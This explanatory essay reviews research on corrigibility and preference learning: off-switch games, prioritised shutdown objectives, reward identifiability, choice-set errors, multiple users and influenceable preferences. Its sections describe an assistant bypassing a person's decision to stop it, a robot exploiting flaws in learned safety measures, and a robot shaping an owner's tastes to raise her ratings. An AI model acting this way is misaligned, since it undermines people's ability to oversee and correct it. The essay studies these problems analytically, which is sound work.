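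The more completely a robot can learn what people want, the more this matters. A household robot that keeps meeting new situations will not finish learning soon, and under this argument it has no reason to stop asking in the meantime. The problem is more worrying for a system that learns much faster than people can check its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that even a robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly may lack some fact about the world that she has. For example, it might plan a route without knowing that a bridge is out, and would then still benefit from letting her decide.

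### When each side knows something different

The robot may also have facts that the person lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that this can give an AI assistant a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

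| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she can base her decision only on her system's version. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she allows it. The average result is 1 point. They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. She can then infer from the wait that the code is new, and she allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75 points, the best they can achieve, although the assistant now bypasses her half the time.

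Always waiting is among the best policies if she knows everything the assistant knows, while an assistant that knows everything she knows never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, and at first she can't tell two of them apart. The assistant's best policy is then always to wait, which earns an average of 1 point. Once she can distinguish all three, always waiting earns an average of 7/6, but the assistant can raise that to 4/3 by running one type of code without asking.

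Letting the assistant send one more message before it acts can also make it defer less, changing the best policy from always waiting to waiting arbitrarily rarely. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is again one of the best policies, but a robot with dozens of sensors could rarely do this in the time she has to decide.

By definition, the assistant bypasses her here only when doing so raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still harm her, because the payoff in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. Their game lasts a single round and has no penalty for asking, and they cite a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave as showing that the original result also requires feedback without a penalty.

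### Putting shutdown ahead of the task

If uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee deference, a designer can reward deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task.

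The agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the safety objectives. In an example with only the first and last objectives, the first gives the robot +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, with a weight of 11. The last is the task, which is worth between −10 and 10 points, with a weight of 1. The robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and the person is wrong half the time.

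| | Deference | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −11 | 9 | −2 |
| Wait | 11 | 4.5 | 15.5 |

The robot waits, even though it would act if it considered only the task score. Waiting is always worth 22 points more on the first objective, and the task can never make a difference of more than 20. The robot therefore waits no matter how sure it is, how often the person errs or which of them knows more, including in the cases that Garber and colleagues found.

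The robot in this example loses 4.5 points of task value each time. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a robot can do either without the other. His guarantee that the robot does no harm on average holds only if the person switches it off whenever she should expect harm, and if switching it off is itself harmless on average.

In practice, a robot would have to learn some of these objectives, and the learned versions would contain errors. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors. If each of the three safety margins in his formula is 10 points, the probability is at most 3% when the combined error is 0.1, but an error of 5 puts the limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well the robot can measure truthfulness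 or reversibility, and the robot might exploit flaws in those measures as it would in any other learned reward.

A further theorem covers tasks with many steps and robots that create other agents, but its conditions are very restrictive. The margins must exceed a threshold that rises with the weight on future rewards, and they can't grow freely because they depend on the same weights as the threshold. As stated, the conditions can hold only if a reward one step away counts for less than an eleventh of an immediate one, and a robot that discounts the future so heavily could hardly plan even a short task.

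Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the robot's uncertainty but change what it assumes about preferences. Standard methods require a person to choose between any two options, even if she can't compare them. She may then pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the robot will interpret the reversal as a mistake. If it concludes that she errs half the time, waiting is worth only 1 point in the original example and acting is worth 2, so it stops deferring to her even though she has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to call two options incomparable, and that the robot's model should allow for this.

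They also propose a stricter ranking than Nayebi's. They start from a theorem by Thornley, which holds that a robot that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, while one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. A robot that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues avoid the dilemma by making the preference depend on what the person says. If she tells the robot to shut down, shutting down is better, and if she tells it to stay on, staying on is better. Her instruction has *lexical priority* over the task, meaning that the robot compares two options on the task only if they follow the instruction equally well. Nayebi's weights have this effect only while the task reward stays within a known limit, whereas lexical priority holds however large the reward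 becomes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this rule, though simple to state, would be hard for a robot to learn from preference data.

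## What human behaviour cannot settle

The robots in the previous sections all depend on Russell's third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and a robot observes only the behaviour.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward, and $p$ is her *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all her biases. The robot observes the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and must infer the pair from it. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the robot already knows what she would do in every situation.

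Suppose the garden's owner always takes the gravel. At least three explanations fit.

| Worth of gravel and lawn to her | How she chooses | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | Always the best route | Stay off the grass |
| −8 and −3 | Always the worst route | Drive across the lawn |
| 0 and 0 | Gravel, whatever the routes are worth | Either |

The first two owners have opposite rewards and would act alike in every other garden too. For any planner $p$, we can define a planner $-p$ that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its opposite. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish $p$ with reward $R$ from $-p$ with reward $-R$. Demonstrations in several environments can resolve some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but they can't distinguish these two pairs. Asking the owner doesn't help by itself, because a perfectly mistaken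 person would also give the wrong answer.

Without assumptions about the planner, the process that turns a human's reward into behaviour, every possible reward fits the human's behaviour. So whatever the robot does, its regret under at least one of those rewards is at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to help the robot rule out the second owner, absurd as she seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The second owner's program is the first owner's with two minus signs added, so it is almost the same length. The third explanation may have the shortest program of all, because any program for a pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the owner's behaviour, and this one contains little else.

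A realistic explanation also has to specify how far each of a person's choices departs from what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to include the size of every such effect. They offer only a qualitative argument that this makes realistic explanations longer, and they label the claim a conjecture. The argument about the two minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

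They conclude that a robot needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. The noisily rational choice model already makes one such assumption. Its formula uses the reward only in the product $\beta r$, so the perfectly mistaken owner is an owner with a negative $\beta$. Designers rule her out by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which is sensible but isn't something the robot learned by watching her.

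In *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who played losing moves against the program AlphaGo. The better explanation is that Go is too hard for people to play perfectly, not that he wanted to lose. Russell therefore wants machines to account for how people think. This is a good answer in practice, but it relies on knowing beforehand that champions try to win. Behaviour can be the main source of evidence about preferences, but not the only input.

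### What unlimited data would show

Even with a correct model of the person, some data can't determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward into what the robot would observe in the limit of infinite data. Two rewards with the same $f$ are indistinguishable. Whether this matters depends on what the robot wants to calculate, which they write as another function $g$. The data are sufficient if

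$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. In other words, the robot can tolerate confusing two rewards if both lead it to do the same thing.

An owner who never errs and always takes the gravel shows only that the grass penalty is at least 1 point per second. If another owner sometimes errs, and the robot knows that her $\beta$ is 0.2 and sees her take the gravel 73% of the time, it can work out that the routes differ by 5 points and that the penalty is 2 points per second. Either owner's choices are enough for the robot to pick the right route in this garden. In a garden where five seconds on grass save twenty seconds of travel, the robot should cross the lawn only if the penalty is below 4, which it can determine only from the choices of the owner who sometimes errs.

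Some ambiguities about a person's reward matter only when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the outcomes give the same average as 5 and 5, so a person's choices of action may never show which pair is right. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the reward that preserves this average *S′-redistribution*. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 9 points under the first pair and 5 under the second. An ambiguity that never affected a robot's behaviour on dry paths could therefore affect it on icy ones.

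### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a robot can learn from people with systematic biases. They simulated the people, because nobody can assign a real person a bias or observe her true reward. They started from the standard equation for planning and changed one part at a time to produce optimism, short-sightedness, an illusion of control and other biases.

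The robot had the correct model of the person in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 candidate rewards. Every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting at which the robot learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

A simulated driving task shows why. A driver has to merge, and the robot considers four possible rewards.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true reward |
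|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other cars whatever her reward is, so her driving reveals almost nothing about it. Drivers who plan fewer steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merge.

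The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the robot assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't consider a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes only random error concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed random error, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, but they haven't tested this with anyone.

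### How accurate the model has to be

Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. It therefore matters how quickly a small error in the model leads to a large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

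In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her reward favours numbers near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so small that her behaviour hardly differs from the robot's model on average. If the robot sees her choose 1, it infers that she likes large numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observations with continuous actions, they can construct a person like this for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible error.

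The construction places her bias at exactly the actions the robot happened to see, so it is unlikely to describe anyone real. Under a smoother model of behaviour, the expected error has a limit:

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. $D$ measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the situations she visits. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive to her as a reward parameter rises, it must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further.

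The size of $c$ matters a great deal. If $D$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 2, the average squared error is at most 0.05. If $c$ is 0.01, the limit is 10, which is too loose to constrain a parameter between 0 and 1. Ordinary tasks can also break the condition. In a three-by-three grid, Hong and colleagues found a case in which moving up was best for low and high values of a parameter but not for values in between.

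Researchers tested whether a more accurate model of a person goes with a more accurate inferred reward. They used three grid worlds and Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. With simulated people, a smaller error in the model went with a smaller error in the reward in both settings. The researchers then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the combined flights and mixed its behaviour into a near-optimal model. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as they mixed in more of this behaviour.

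This is encouraging, but every improved model in that test included part of the correct model. A psychologist refining a model of human error has no correct model to draw on, and may remove one mistake while adding another. The analysis also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, so it doesn't address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

### Options she didn't have

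A robot that correctly models how a person chooses can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options she considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

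They simulated this kind of error on four grids containing lava. A program chose the best demonstration from one set of options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. The regret in the table is how much less true reward the robot got than one that knew the right options, so a negative number means the error helped. Each row averages 24 cases.

| Options the robot assumes | Was the best option open to her? | Average regret |
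|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very large regret, up to 24.7. In such cases, the person has only bad options and picks the least bad. If the robot's list contains nothing worse than her choice, the robot infers that she wanted the worst thing available. In one example, it inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys, when she disliked both.

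Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, so that the list is likely to include everything the person considered. That helps with the last row but not with the one above it. The woman who guides a heavy arm along a low path because she can't lift it belongs in the fourth row, and adding more heights she couldn't reach to the list wouldn't help the robot. Because the option sets were random, the averages are also a poor guide to how often real people cause each kind of error.

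### What people judge when they compare

Comparisons seem to avoid this problem, since the robot knows which two clips it showed. But it still has to know what the person looks for in them. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that she adds up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In a world without chance, this *regret* is

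$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(r(\xi) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still earn from state $s$.

Suppose the garden robot loses 1 point per second and earns 20 points when it reaches the shed, which is 12 seconds away. In one clip, it drives towards the shed for four seconds. In the other, it drives in a circle for four seconds and ends where it began.

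| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the shed | −4 | 12 | 8 − (−4 + 12) = 0 |
| In a circle | −4 | 8 | 8 − (−4 + 8) = 4 |

The summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that she picks each clip 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the regret model predicts that she picks the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible. A robot using the usual model has to fit her choice by assigning reward to something in the clip, such as being near the shed, and it may then seek that reward instead of delivering the tools.

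Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned using regret led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. However, calculating regret requires finding the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, which is also why inverse reward design takes so much computation.

Another possibility is to try to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested showing people the quantities a preference model assumes they use, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. All three significantly affected people's answers. Showing the quantities requires already knowing the true reward, so training and rewording are more practical.

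### When several people share a robot

So far the robot has served one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that maximises some combination of several people's rewards, such as their sum. People then no longer share the robot's objective, and they may gain by misleading it.

Suppose two housemates demonstrate the temperature they like, and the robot sets the average. Anna wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 22, so they get 20. If Ben demonstrates 26 instead, the average is 22 and he gets what he wants. Anna can respond by demonstrating 14, which brings the average back to 20.

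Fickinger and colleagues connect this to Gibbard's theorem from voting theory. They call a rule *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does later, a straightforward rule that involves no randomness must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences. But if three housemates each want the temperature as close as possible to their own favourite, a robot could choose the middle request, and nobody would gain by exaggerating.

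A person can also manipulate maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a misleading demonstration. In one experiment on a five-by-six grid, two people each gave one demonstration, and the robot learned a single reward from both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two wanted similar things, but when their goals differed, a program found a misleading demonstration that served her better.

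People have less reason to lie in their demonstrations if they receive the results themselves. In a version of the game where each person repeatedly chooses an option and receives its reward, someone who pretends that her second choice is her favourite loses some reward every time. If her favourite is worth just under 0.6 and the next best is worth at least 0.2 less, she does best by being honest when there are more than six turns. This result assumes that the robot then acts only once. A household robot would act thousands of times after a few demonstrations, which would restore the incentive to lie.

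Honest behaviour can also leave out information the robot needs, such as how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose two people value option A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone demonstrates only their favourite, A wins by two to one, even though its total value is 1.1 and B's is 1.9.

One way to avoid such compromises is to give different people different robots. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a few groups while learning one reward for each group. They avoid giving each user a separate policy partly for regulatory reasons. In the United States, for example, a powered exoskeleton for medical use needs software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user. A separate reward for each user would also have to be learned from very few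 labels.

The researchers tested the method with 30 simulated users, who differed in how much they cared about qualities such as posture and energy use in four simulated walking or running robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With three or five groups and error-free labels, the method outperformed both a single shared policy and separate policies on all four robots. This held for the average user, the worst-off 30% and a measure that penalises inequality. The pattern largely held when the researchers altered up to 28% of the labels.

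Some users still did badly. On the four-legged Ant robot, the average score was 0.47 out of 1, but the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17. Kim and colleagues leave real people and physical robots to future work. Grouping also doesn't help housemates who disagree about a robot they share.

Someone also has to choose how to compare policies that affect several people. If one policy gives three people 9, 9 and 3 points and another gives each of them 6, the first has the higher average and the second is better for the worst-off person. No record of their behaviour determines which policy is right. In *Human Compatible*, Russell favours giving everyone's preferences equal weight, and he discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that a wish to see others suffer should not count. Both are moral positions that a designer would have to add to what the robot learns.

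### Preferences that the robot can change

A person's preferences change, and a robot that lives with her may influence them. Suppose an owner now prefers stew to sweets, but would come to love sweets if her robot served them for months.

| What the robot does | Value by her present preferences | Value by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps serving stew | 6 | 6 |
| Gets her used to sweets | 3 | 9 |

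A robot that maximises her future ratings will serve sweets. Her ratings will be sincere, so even a perfect model of how she answers won't reveal a problem. A robot that always follows the preferences she has now will keep serving stew, but it would also go on cooking meat for someone who had since decided to become vegetarian.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of what a system should do when preferences change. Each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. For instance, requiring approval from both the owner's present self and her future self can rule out almost everything that changes her, including changes she would welcome.

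Russell, who co-wrote that paper, had already warned in *Human Compatible* that a machine might satisfy people by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. He points out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, which a robot could learn too. An owner may welcome a cookery course but resent being fed sweets for months, even if both change her tastes. But a robot could also influence these higher-order preferences.

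### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) question the goal of learning preferences, arguing that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. One owner may avoid the lawn because she loves the grass, and another because she promised her neighbour to look after it. Both could have the same penalty of 2 points per second, but if the neighbour moves away, only the second has a reason to change her mind. They also argue that some values can't be placed on a common scale, that a rational person need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

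"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning a system with standards that suit its social role, rather than with people's preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. A household robot would then keep a knife away from visitors because a good household assistant does that, even if its owner cares little about their safety. Such standards handle conflicts between people better than adding up rewards does, because they can protect someone whose preferences the robot has never observed.

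Russell can answer part of the criticism, because his "preferences" cover everything a person cares about, including promises and other people. A sufficiently rich reward could give the grass a different value once the neighbour has gone. But this doesn't settle which preferences a robot should refuse to serve, a question that role-based standards answer more directly. Even with such standards, a robot told to be a considerate assistant still has to infer what consideration requires in a particular kitchen, and much of its evidence will again come from what people say and do.
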